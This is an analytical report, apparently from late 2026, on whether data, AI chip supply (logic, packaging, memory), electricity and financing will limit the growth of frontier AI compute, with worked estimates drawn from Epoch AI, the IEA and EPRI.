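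The method needs very little human text. According to an estimate cited in *AI in 2030*, DeepSeek trained its R1 model to reason using tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, and the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them. By that estimate, it generated tens of thousands of tokens for each human-written one.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think that training on such self-generated data, in simulations and in the real world, may overcome a shortage of high-quality data "relatively smoothly". Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit commercially if they were right, but recent results support them. The results they list include hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks.

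The method may work less well where no program can check the answer. A computer can test whether code runs, but it cannot easily test whether a business strategy is wise or a history essay is fair. Developers can use another model to grade the answers, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. If skill in mathematics and programming carries over to other fields, checkable problems could replace much of the missing text. Otherwise, models may keep improving quickly in fields with checkable answers and slowly in the rest.

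Generating data this way also takes a lot of compute, because the model must produce every attempt before it can learn from any of them. A developer that avoids a data shortage by this route will therefore need more chips.

### Are good tasks now the scarce input?

People contribute the tasks for this kind of training and the environments in which models attempt them. For a programming task, the environment might be a copy of a software project, the tools to edit it, and tests that show whether the change works.

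Problems can become useless for training as models improve. The method DeepSeek uses compares a model's attempts at the same problem with one another. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times, succeeds four times, and gets one point for each success. The average score is 0.25, so training reinforces the four successes, which scored above average, and discourages the twelve failures, which scored below it. If the model succeeds every time or fails every time, all its scores equal the average and it learns nothing. Developers therefore need a continuing supply of problems that the current model solves only some of the time.

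Harder problems probably cost more to make, since someone has to design them and make sure the checker rejects wrong answers. *AI in 2030* predicts that difficult problems with easily checked answers will become especially valuable, along with data on subjects the web covers poorly, such as programming languages with little public code.

This makes a shortage of tasks plausible, but prices would be better evidence, and developers rarely disclose what they pay. *AI in 2030* estimates that compute makes up about half the cost of developing a model and that staff are the next largest expense, but it doesn't price tasks or environments separately. Its estimates are also based on models developed before this kind of reinforcement learning became common. A shortage might be hard to see in such estimates anyway, because a developer whose own engineers build environments would record the cost as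 salaries.

A shortage might not last, because developers can turn existing software projects into tasks and use better models to help write new ones. Unlike the stock of human text, the supply of tasks can grow when developers spend more on it.

### What a data bottleneck would look like

If data were the binding constraint, a developer that obtained more of it would progress faster without more chips. Outsiders cannot test this directly, so they have to rely on indirect signs.

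Epoch AI notes that leading developers have spent far more on compute than on data, and would expect this to reverse if data became a bottleneck. The enormous compute bills of 2026 suggest that this has not happened. However, a developer short of text may buy more chips to generate synthetic data, so high spending on compute does not rule out a data shortage.

Developers that lacked text might also train models that were too large for their datasets. DeepSeek's V4 does not fit this pattern. It has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 21 per weight, or about 670 per weight in use. Neither figure suggests a shortage of text when compared with Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight. The comparison is inexact because Chinchilla's ratio comes from models that use all their weights for every token.

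Uneven progress would be a subtler sign of a data shortage. If models improved quickly in programming and mathematics but slowly in fields without checkable answers, the slower fields might lack suitable training data. Genewein and colleagues' list of achievements leans heavily towards mathematics and software, which fits this explanation but also fits a simpler one, that developers concentrate on programming because customers pay for it.

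The evidence is more consistent with data shortages in subjects where good tasks are hard to write or answers are hard to check than with a general shortage. It does not show that a lack of data had slowed frontier development as a whole by late 2026. Public text could become a wider constraint around 2028, but only if synthetic data and reinforcement learning turn out to be poor substitutes for it.

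## Can enough AI chips be made?

New factories can add to the supply of AI chips, but only slowly. A developer that wants more computing power in 2027 depends on factories planned years earlier and on a few suppliers that all its rivals also use.

An AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's weights and feed them to the logic dies quickly. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of these chips but do not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced logic. Three companies make the memory: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

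TSMC prints circuits onto wafers, which are thin discs of silicon, and cuts them into logic dies. Meanwhile, memory makers stack memory dies, often eight or twelve high. TSMC then mounts the logic dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. AI chips need this process, called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between the parts.

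Whichever is scarcest, logic, memory or packaging, is the binding constraint on the number of finished chips.

The capacities and production times below are Epoch AI's estimates. The dates of relief come mostly from what manufacturers told investors in 2026.

| Part | Capacity | Made before the chip ships | Relief expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | 3.2–3.5 million wafers for the chips of 2025 | about 16 weeks | new plants from the third quarter of 2027 and in 2028 |
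| CoWoS packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | about 8 weeks | no firm date; Intel's alternative should grow in 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | at least 8 weeks | 2028 at the earliest; after 2030 according to SK hynix |

Even when every factory has spare capacity, a new order takes about four months to become a finished chip, and installing the chip in a data centre takes up to three more.

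### Packaging and memory

Packaging was the bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The four big US chip designers were taking nearly all the CoWoS wafers TSMC could produce. TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later, and the shortage eased.

Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports from supply-chain sources that packaging was still short in September 2026. TSMC has promised to ensure enough capacity (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026), but it does not disclose how much it has, so the promise is hard to check.

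Customers can also turn to Intel for packaging. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* reports that Intel's method, EMIB-T, was meeting its yield targets in July and that Intel was preparing to produce more for 2027. Because two companies are expanding, packaging is probably the most likely of the three shortages to ease soon.

AI chip packages keep getting bigger. TSMC's current ones cover 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*, and the company plans a version with 14 times that area for 2028, with room for 20 memory stacks. Fewer large packages fit on a wafer, so the number of chips can grow more slowly than the number of wafers, although each chip does more.

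Memory became the scarcest part in 2025, largely because each chip now uses much more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the older H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory made up about two-thirds of the increase. By the second half of 2025 they were buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since US export controls had blocked its sale to China.

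In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. SK hynix (2026) has since told investors that demand will exceed supply through 2030, because the newest memory is hard to make and new plants take a long time to build. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) quotes the company as saying its memory is "effectively sold out" through 2029. A Chinese account of the same investor call, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026), reports that customers want more than twice as much memory as the company can supply.

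SK hynix has an obvious interest in this forecast. In the third quarter of 2026 its operating profit was 80% of its revenue, and its shares rose 11% on the news. "Effectively sold out" also includes volumes still under negotiation, while signed contracts cover somewhat more than half of capacity in 2027 and 2028. But the contracts typically run for five years, and customers pay deposits. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and their lithography machines, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected a glut by 2028.

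Memory makers, however, do worry about a glut. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that SK hynix's newest plant will reach full capacity at the end of 2026. The company is rushing to build the shells of more plants, but it will open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand appears. So the shortage is partly a business decision, which fits Leicht's expectation that suppliers will be too sceptical about future demand to build enough.

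Designers can equip more AI chips with the same number of memory dies by using shorter stacks. Ninety-six dies make eight stacks of twelve or twelve stacks of eight, so the shorter stacks are enough for 50% more chips. SK hynix says some customers are doing this. Each chip then has a third less memory, unless each die holds more, as next-generation dies will.

### Competing with phones for logic

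Logic chips were easier to get than memory in 2025 because the factories that make them for AI also make them for phones, laptops and network equipment. AI chips used only about 12% of the most advanced wafers, so a designer that ran short of logic could outbid a phone maker. To get more memory, it had to wait for new capacity.

AI chip designers can't keep outbidding other buyers for wafers indefinitely. If their wafer use doubled every year while total output stayed flat, their share would reach 24% after one year, 48% after two and 96% after three, leaving almost no other buyers to outbid.

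Chip output will grow. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC is spending $60 billion to $64 billion on expansion and equipment in 2026 and has nearly 25 construction projects under way. Its second plant in Arizona should start production in the third quarter of 2027, a little earlier than planned. A plant in Taiwan for its 3-nanometre process, which many of the next AI chips will use, should follow in the first half of 2028. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting older equipment to that process, and it expects to double its capacity for the newer 2-nanometre process in 2027.

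Epoch AI nevertheless expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, as AI takes a larger share of the most advanced capacity. In September 2026, well before the new plants open, Chen's sources already described both the 3- and 2-nanometre processes as being in short supply.

### How fast supply is growing

Epoch AI publishes several growth rates for AI computing power, and they are easy to confuse because they measure different things.

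The world's installed stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Epoch AI reports that the new capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown more slowly than the stock since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. Capacity for agentic inference, in which a model carries out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

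The stock can grow faster than sales for a while after a surge like that of 2023, but the two rates converge. Say that the stock was 1 at the end of 2024 and tripled in 2025, which is about what Epoch AI estimates. Sales in 2025 were then 2. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year from there, and nobody retires any chips, the stock develops like this:

| Year | New chips | Stock at year's end | Growth of the stock |
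|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 | 3 | 3-fold |
| 2026 | 5 | 8 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 12.5 | 20.5 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 31.25 | 51.75 | 2.5-fold |

The same entry in *Data Insights* puts the latest annual growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, so the convergence seems well advanced. That makes 2.5-fold a better starting point for a forecast than 3.3-fold, unless sales accelerate again.

Chipmakers might be able to make enough AI chips. Epoch AI sees some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and could be a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the average chip was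 more powerful.

Agentic inference has probably grown fastest because it depends so much on memory. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that H100-equivalents compare chips only by how much arithmetic they can do, regardless of their memory. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the weights and stored data about everything the model has read and written so far. The logic dies are idle for much of this time. Faster memory reduces the idle time even if the chip's arithmetic is no faster, and long tasks gain the most because they have the most stored data to fetch.

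### How short chips were in 2026

Demand may be growing faster than any of these measures of supply. The tenfold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates would outrun even the capacity for agentic inference. Whether demand has already overtaken supply depends on how much each request asks of the chips. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, could write with a large open model called Kimi K2.6:

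| Tokens the model reads per request | Tokens it can write per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. So there was plenty of capacity for short requests, but for the longest ones, demand could have been from less than half of supply to eight times as much.

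If demand grows tenfold a year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of demand to supply roughly triples every year. For requests of 25,000 tokens, demand would overtake supply within five months on the high estimate and in about three years on the low one. Epoch AI based the high estimate on reports that Apple lets some of its engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, and extended that figure to every software engineer who uses AI daily. This makes the estimate shaky, because Apple is one of the world's richest companies and its allowance is a poor guide to what the average employer would pay for.

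The behaviour of buyers and sellers is firmer evidence. In 2026, providers were rationing their services while the cost of renting chips rose. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause of the increase. Anthropic may pay more each year for xAI's data centres alone than it spent on all its compute in 2025.

This evidence concerns chips in operation, which can be scarce because buildings, power lines or the chips themselves are late. For example, a lack of chips may not have caused the late deliveries behind Microsoft's cut to its spending forecast. The memory makers' order books are better evidence of a shortage in chip production itself. They may exaggerate the shortage somewhat, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order too much. SK hynix, however, says the volumes reflect its customers' actual purchasing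 plans.

### Room to outgrow the industry

OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry only while there are chips they can take over from other users. In May 2026, Josh You tried to estimate how long this could continue.

Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running yet. If chips take three months to start running, about 16 million were in use, and if they take six months, about 12 million. He estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the chips in use. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, open models, and work on biology, robotics and recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the posts in an Instagram feed.

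Epoch AI published newer estimates in September 2026: 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for xAI. These total about 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million, so the five labs' share is probably, but not certainly, less than half. DeepMind's figure is especially uncertain, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other uses.

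The time left follows from a simple formula:

**share after t years = starting share × (developers' growth ÷ world growth)^t**

Josh You's example starts with OpenAI and Anthropic holding a combined 20% of the world's compute. It assumes their compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock grows threefold. The right-hand column below replaces threefold with 2.5-fold, the growth rate of new sales.

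| Years | World stock grows 3-fold a year | World stock grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | more than exists |
| 5 | 84% | |

In his example, the two companies would reach 80% in just under five years, around the end of 2030. With 2.5-fold annual growth, they would reach it in about three years, near the end of 2028, and would need every AI chip in the world a few months later. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world total. Over three years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 64, and 2.5-fold growth by about 16.

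In practice, developers would probably run short of chips before reaching 80%. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute. Google and Meta want chips for their own models. Meta also needs them for the recommender systems that bring in much of its revenue, so it is unlikely to give them up cheaply. If the combined compute of all five frontier developers grew fourfold a year from 38% of the world's total, while that total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need all of it in about two years. Renting from one another, as Anthropic does from xAI, doesn't add to their combined compute.

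Josh You calls his estimates of developers' compute tentative and says there is too little data to establish a stable trend. OpenAI's forecast implies slower growth. The company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts of data centres in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power use would grow 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold. If chips kept improving at the same rate, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If the world's compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a 20% share would again take about five years to reach 80%. The headroom would last longer only because OpenAI's growth had already slowed.

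The industry could also speed up to meet the two companies' demand. But once the companies had used up the headroom, global spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth.

The stock of computing power would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, which is why Josh You does not expect growth to stop. A dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. In the earlier table, the stock reached 3, of which 2 was new that year. If spending then stayed flat, the next three years' purchases would be 2.6, 3.4 and 4.4, and the stock would grow by 87%, 60% and 49%, ignoring any chips that wear out. That would be a marked slowdown from the threefold growth of 2025, even with every chip factory still running.

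## Is electricity the limit?

A developer can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years, but some of the equipment that powers it can take five years to arrive. If the developer orders both on the same day, the building could stand idle for three years.

People use "power shortage" for several problems. A country might generate too little electricity over the year, or too little at peak hours. A site might lack a connection to the grid, or manufacturers might deliver transformers and turbines too late. A remedy for one problem may not help with the others. For example, a new power station does not help a site waiting for a grid connection.

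### Energy, peaks, connections and equipment

Gigawatts measure how fast a data centre uses electricity, and terawatt-hours (TWh) measure how much it uses in total. A site that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh.

Data centres use only a small share of the electricity generated each year. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025. That is 1.7% of the world's consumption, which the IEA estimates at 28,600 TWh in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026). AI uses a few percent of US electricity, less than lighting (8%) or air conditioning (12%), according to Epoch AI.

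Existing power stations could also produce more. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) models a future in which demand is high and few new plants open by 2030. In that scenario, gas and coal plants run more, so data centres still get their electricity, but emissions are higher.

A grid can have plenty of electricity in most hours but none to spare when demand peaks, such as on a hot afternoon. Utilities build enough plants for the few days a year when demand is highest, so many plants are idle the rest of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, one gas plant in Maryland produces only 2% of what it could. A data centre runs day and night, so it adds to peak demand unless it can cut its use during those hours.

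A site also needs a grid connection. Before allowing one, a grid operator studies how it would change the flow of power and whether the network needs upgrades. These studies are badly backlogged. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, reports that the median power plant waited less than 20 months for its connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Epoch AI gives a similar figure, more than 55 months, for requests of 200 megawatts or more.

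Power equipment can also cause delays. Factories make high-voltage transformers to order, and recent deliveries have taken five years or longer, according to *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026). Horton, who worked in the British government's energy department for eight years, adds that waits of more than five years are now common for large gas turbines. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025.

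| What the site needs | Lead time | Against two years for the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| More output from existing plants | almost none | shorter |
| A new solar or wind farm | 1–5 years | similar |
| Supply at peak hours | none if the site can cut its use; otherwise that of a new plant | shorter or longer |
| A grid connection of 200 megawatts or more | over 4½ years | more than twice as long |
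| A large gas turbine | often over 5 years | at least 2½ times as long |
| A high-voltage transformer | 5 years or more | at least 2½ times as long |

Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that new transmission lines can take three to five times as long as large data centres or renewable power plants.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, uses the term "speed-to-power" for how soon a site can get the electricity its chips need. The term is useful because the dispute is mostly about when developers can get power rather than whether the power exists.

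### From one gigawatt to a training run

Epoch AI worked out what a 10-gigawatt cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips could train. A tenth of that gives the figures for one gigawatt:

| Step | One gigawatt |
|---|---|
| Power per chip, with cooling and other equipment | about 2,700 watts |
| Number of chips | 370,000 |
| Combined top speed | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second |
| Utilisation | 30% |
| Duration | 100 days (8.64 million seconds) |
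| Size of the run | about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A gigawatt is therefore enough for a run ten times the size of Grok 4's. The speed per chip seems to assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is up to twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic in the opening example. With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would be about half as large.

Newer chips need less power for a given run. The run of 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP that would need 44 gigawatts on H100s would need about 18 gigawatts on the newer chips.

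### How much power developers will want

The best-known forecast for single training runs is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, produced with Epoch AI. It starts from a simple relation:

**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)**

Longer runs spread the same work over more days, and more efficient chips do more work per watt, so both reduce the power needed at any moment. EPRI assumes that each year training compute grows 4.2-fold, runs get 10–20% longer, and efficiency improves by 33–52%. The middle values give 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.6-fold growth in power a year. Allowing for uncertainty in all three, EPRI estimates a range of 2.2-fold to 2.9-fold. The largest runs used about 100 megawatts in early 2025, so they would need 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and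 4 to 16 gigawatts by 2030.

This forecast shows how much power developers would need to stay on trend. EPRI did not model whether utilities could supply that much, and doubts that training runs of 10 gigawatts will be feasible by 2030. The upper half of the range assumes that once runs stop getting much longer, developers will add chips faster, which they may not do.

The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly double the 2025 figure, and AI-focused data centres to triple their use. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the 2030 total slightly higher, at 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency lowered its outlook because it expects shortages of memory, packaging and power equipment to persist. Since the forecast already accounts for these shortages, it cannot show that there will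 be enough power for everything developers want to build.

In fact, it implies a slowdown. Tripling in five years is growth of about 25% a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more efficient each year. Together these would let computing power grow about 1.75-fold a year (1.25 × 1.4), well below the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. This calculation is rough and probably too pessimistic. For 2025, when electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50%, the same method gives 2.1-fold growth in computing power, but Epoch AI's estimate is about threefold.

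The IEA also uses satellite images to track construction at 93 large AI sites. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in the two years to September 2026 and should reach about 50 gigawatts when the sites are complete. The agency infers capacity from the images, and the sites may not use all of it. Still, their built capacity grew about threefold a year despite slow grids.

Forecasts of total demand have quickly become outdated. EPRI assumed 10 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide in 2025, half of it in the United States, and projected more than 50 gigawatts in the United States by 2030. Epoch AI has since estimated worldwide capacity at 30 gigawatts for the last quarter of 2025. If half of that was in the United States, the country already had 15 gigawatts. Epoch AI also finds that the power needs of data centres roughly double every year, and at that rate the United States would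 pass 50 gigawatts in 2027. Anthropic expected the US AI industry to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

### The case that power will stop growth

Horton argues that workarounds can't replace investment in the grid. If AI's power use in the United States grew tenfold between 2025 and 2030, and tenfold again by 2035, it would reach 500 gigawatts, which is more electricity than all American customers buy today. Equipment for the early 2030s must be ordered several years ahead, and she thinks AI companies are ordering far too little. Unless that changes, or the country decides that training more capable models is not a priority, the growth of American AI models will slow "without anyone deciding it should".

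Manufacturers have good reason not to expand on their own. Between 2000 and 2005 the US energy industry added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants, and then the expected demand disappeared. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of the staff in its transformer business. The remaining manufacturers fear another glut, as the memory makers do.

The United States also has little recent experience of expanding its electricity supply quickly. Its electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year on average for two decades, according to Anthropic. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) forecasts US growth of close to 2% for 2026, compared with 5.5% in China.

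Very large sites are the hardest to supply. The head of NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some places could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". The highest-capacity US transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances, so a 10-gigawatt campus would need new lines or its own power plants.

Several executives agree that power holds them back. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects every future data centre to be "power-limited". Their remarks are weak evidence, since both men benefit when utilities and governments hurry to supply power. Microsoft's chips that had nowhere to plug in are better evidence, because a company gains nothing by leaving hardware unused.

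### The case that power only costs more

Epoch AI's December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Developers can afford expensive electricity, and they have several ways to get it without waiting for a grid connection.

Electricity is a small part of what a data centre costs. Estimates by Epoch AI and EPRI imply that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $24 billion to $37 billion, including the chips. Spread over five years, that is about $5 billion to $7 billion a year. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a gigawatt running constantly would cost:

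8.76 billion kilowatt-hours × $0.10 ≈ $0.9 billion a year

Electricity is 11–15% of the total cost, so doubling its price would raise a developer's costs by the same percentage. Many developers would probably pay that to get a site running a year sooner.

AI companies can outbid other buyers for transformers and power, even though higher prices don't make transformer factories work faster. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* considers a national project that would raise sites in Texas and Pennsylvania to 7.4 gigawatts each. This would take only about 2% of Texas's generating capacity and 6% of Pennsylvania's, but the government would probably have to requisition some of it, which a private company cannot do.

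**On-site gas.** A developer can generate its own electricity while it waits for a grid connection, or instead of getting one. xAI says it built its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days, and it ran the site partly on portable gas turbines until the grid could supply more. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Generating power on site is an expensive way to make it reliable. Without the grid as a backup, a data centre needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. The IEA estimates that developers must build 30–70% more capacity than the data centre uses, so a one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generators. The factories that make these generators are sold out, and the IEA cautions that at large scale, on-site gas may not be faster than a grid connection. As of October 2025, Epoch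 AI knew of no plans for an AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power.

Factories can make solar panels and batteries quickly, but a site needs a lot of them. If panels produce a fifth of their maximum output on average, supplying a constant gigawatt takes at least 5 gigawatts of panels, plus batteries for nights and cloudy spells. Horton accepts that this could work for a 100-megawatt site. She thinks it fails at a gigawatt, because private networks of that size need the same high-voltage transformers as the public grid, and these take a long time to get. Ten 100-megawatt sites might avoid this problem, provided a developer can train one model across all ten.

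**Flexible demand.** The Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out* describes a Duke University study (Norris et al., 2025) that found the existing US grid could carry 76 gigawatts of new data centres if they cut their power use for about 22 hours a year. That is 0.25% of the time, so developers would lose almost no computing power, and the grid would not need new plants to cover those hours.

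Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* notes that AI users might find services slower on very hot days. Developers could soften this by sending requests to data centres in other regions or by running on batteries for a few hours. The rules for connecting to the grid are the larger difficulty. Many grid operators handle connection requests in order of arrival and, as Gillett explains, give no credit to plants that would cover their own needs for short periods. The 76 gigawatts are also scattered across the country, and a data centre near spare capacity still needs a connection and a transformer.

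### One training run, many sites

Developers can split a training run across several sites, so they do not have to find all the power in one place. In the simplest method, each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its share of a batch of training text. The sites then exchange and combine the changes they have calculated, and apply the same update to every copy before starting the next batch.

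Epoch AI designed a 10-gigawatt run on this principle. It would use data centres beside 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and link them with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. The main worry is that chips would stand idle while the sites exchange data. In the design, the model trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion:

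2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

One exchange would take about 0.22 seconds, so the run would last at most 5% longer, or about five extra days. This would require connections with 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates the network would cost about $410 million, compared with $240 billion for the data centres and chips.

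Google has already trained Gemini models across data centres in separate metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has tested a model with 340 billion weights on two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) reports that Microsoft and Google are already linking gigawatt sites, ten of which could share a 10-gigawatt run. But nobody has published a run on 23 sites, and more links mean more failures and more permits. Epoch AI expects developers to build the largest single sites they can and to split runs only when they have to.

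The design solves only a local problem, since it needs as much power in total as a single campus would. It also depends on flexible demand. Gas plants that rarely run are kept for peak demand, so a data centre that uses their output must stop using that power on the hottest days.

### Delayed projects and speculative requests

Plans for data centres greatly overstate what companies will build. According to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed schemes in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, 5 gigawatts more than the country uses at its peak. Planned capacity also far exceeds the peak that the grid can support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, and the IEA does not expect companies to build all of it.

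Where grid operators serve requests in order of arrival, a developer has reason to apply early and in several places. If it wants one gigawatt and applies to five utilities, the queues show five gigawatts of demand, four of which won't be built even if power is available. There is a similar gap between plans and construction for on-site power plants. Tom's Hardware reports about 180 gigawatts planned or under construction at US data centres, several times what the IEA expects to be running worldwide by 2030. Satellite images show that builders have broken ground on only about a fifth of the US on-site gas projects.

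Counts of actual construction are more informative. Horton cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that only a third of the 12 gigawatts of US data centre capacity due that year was under construction. That is a serious delay, but the count does not separate projects that lacked power from those that lacked a permit, a tenant or money. Some of the unstarted campuses may also have been speculative from the beginning.

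It is hard to tell why individual projects are delayed. Microsoft paused later phases of a Wisconsin campus for OpenAI in January 2025, and EPRI listed the expansion as possibly cancelled or delayed. By October Microsoft was planning for several gigawatts at its Fairwater site in the same state, so a lack of power probably did not cause the pause. OpenAI's Stargate project had only 0.3 gigawatts running in Texas in April 2026, but six more US sites were under construction, with more than 9 gigawatts due by 2029.

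The clearest effects of scarce power have been higher costs and unused chips, rather than cancelled projects. The shortage raised costs for xAI, which bought turbines, and for Meta, which is having three gas plants built for its Louisiana campus. Microsoft stored chips it could not plug in.

### How long the workarounds could last

A rough calculation shows how limited these workarounds are. Adding the 76 gigawatts of flexible capacity to the IEA's 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas gives 91 to 103 gigawatts. If AI data centres in the United States started from 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and doubled their power every year, they would use all of it by late 2028. With only half of the flexible capacity, they would run out in the first half of that year.

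New power plants and lines would make these dates later. So would slower growth in chip supply. If chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, power demand grows only about 1.8-fold a year. The dates would be earlier if the United States starts with more than half of the world's AI capacity, as it may. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the country had almost three-quarters of the most advanced computing clusters in May 2025.

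A transformer or large turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive around the end of 2031. If developers and utilities don't order enough before the easy capacity runs out, power could limit growth for several years, and paying more would do little to shorten the wait. Computing power would still grow during that time because developers could replace old chips with more efficient ones, but with no new electricity it would grow by at most about 40% a year.

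## How long can the money keep growing?

Factories, power stations and data centres take years to build, so the growth of computing power in 2028 depends largely on how much companies spend in 2026 and 2027. The money comes from the profits that large technology companies make from their other businesses, from investors who buy their bonds and shares, and increasingly from customers who pay to use AI.

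OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Oracle. The cloud company pays for the chips up front, and the developer pays rent over several years, which it hopes to earn back from its own customers. If those customers spend too little, the developer, the cloud company or their lenders lose money.

### From profits to debt

In 2025 the largest technology companies could still pay for AI out of their profits, but Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capex than all their operations bring in. In the third quarter of 2026, those four and Microsoft together spent $230 billion on capex, 118% more than a year earlier, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, the five companies' capex equalled 2.3% of US GDP, up from 1.33% in 2025, although some of it was spent abroad.

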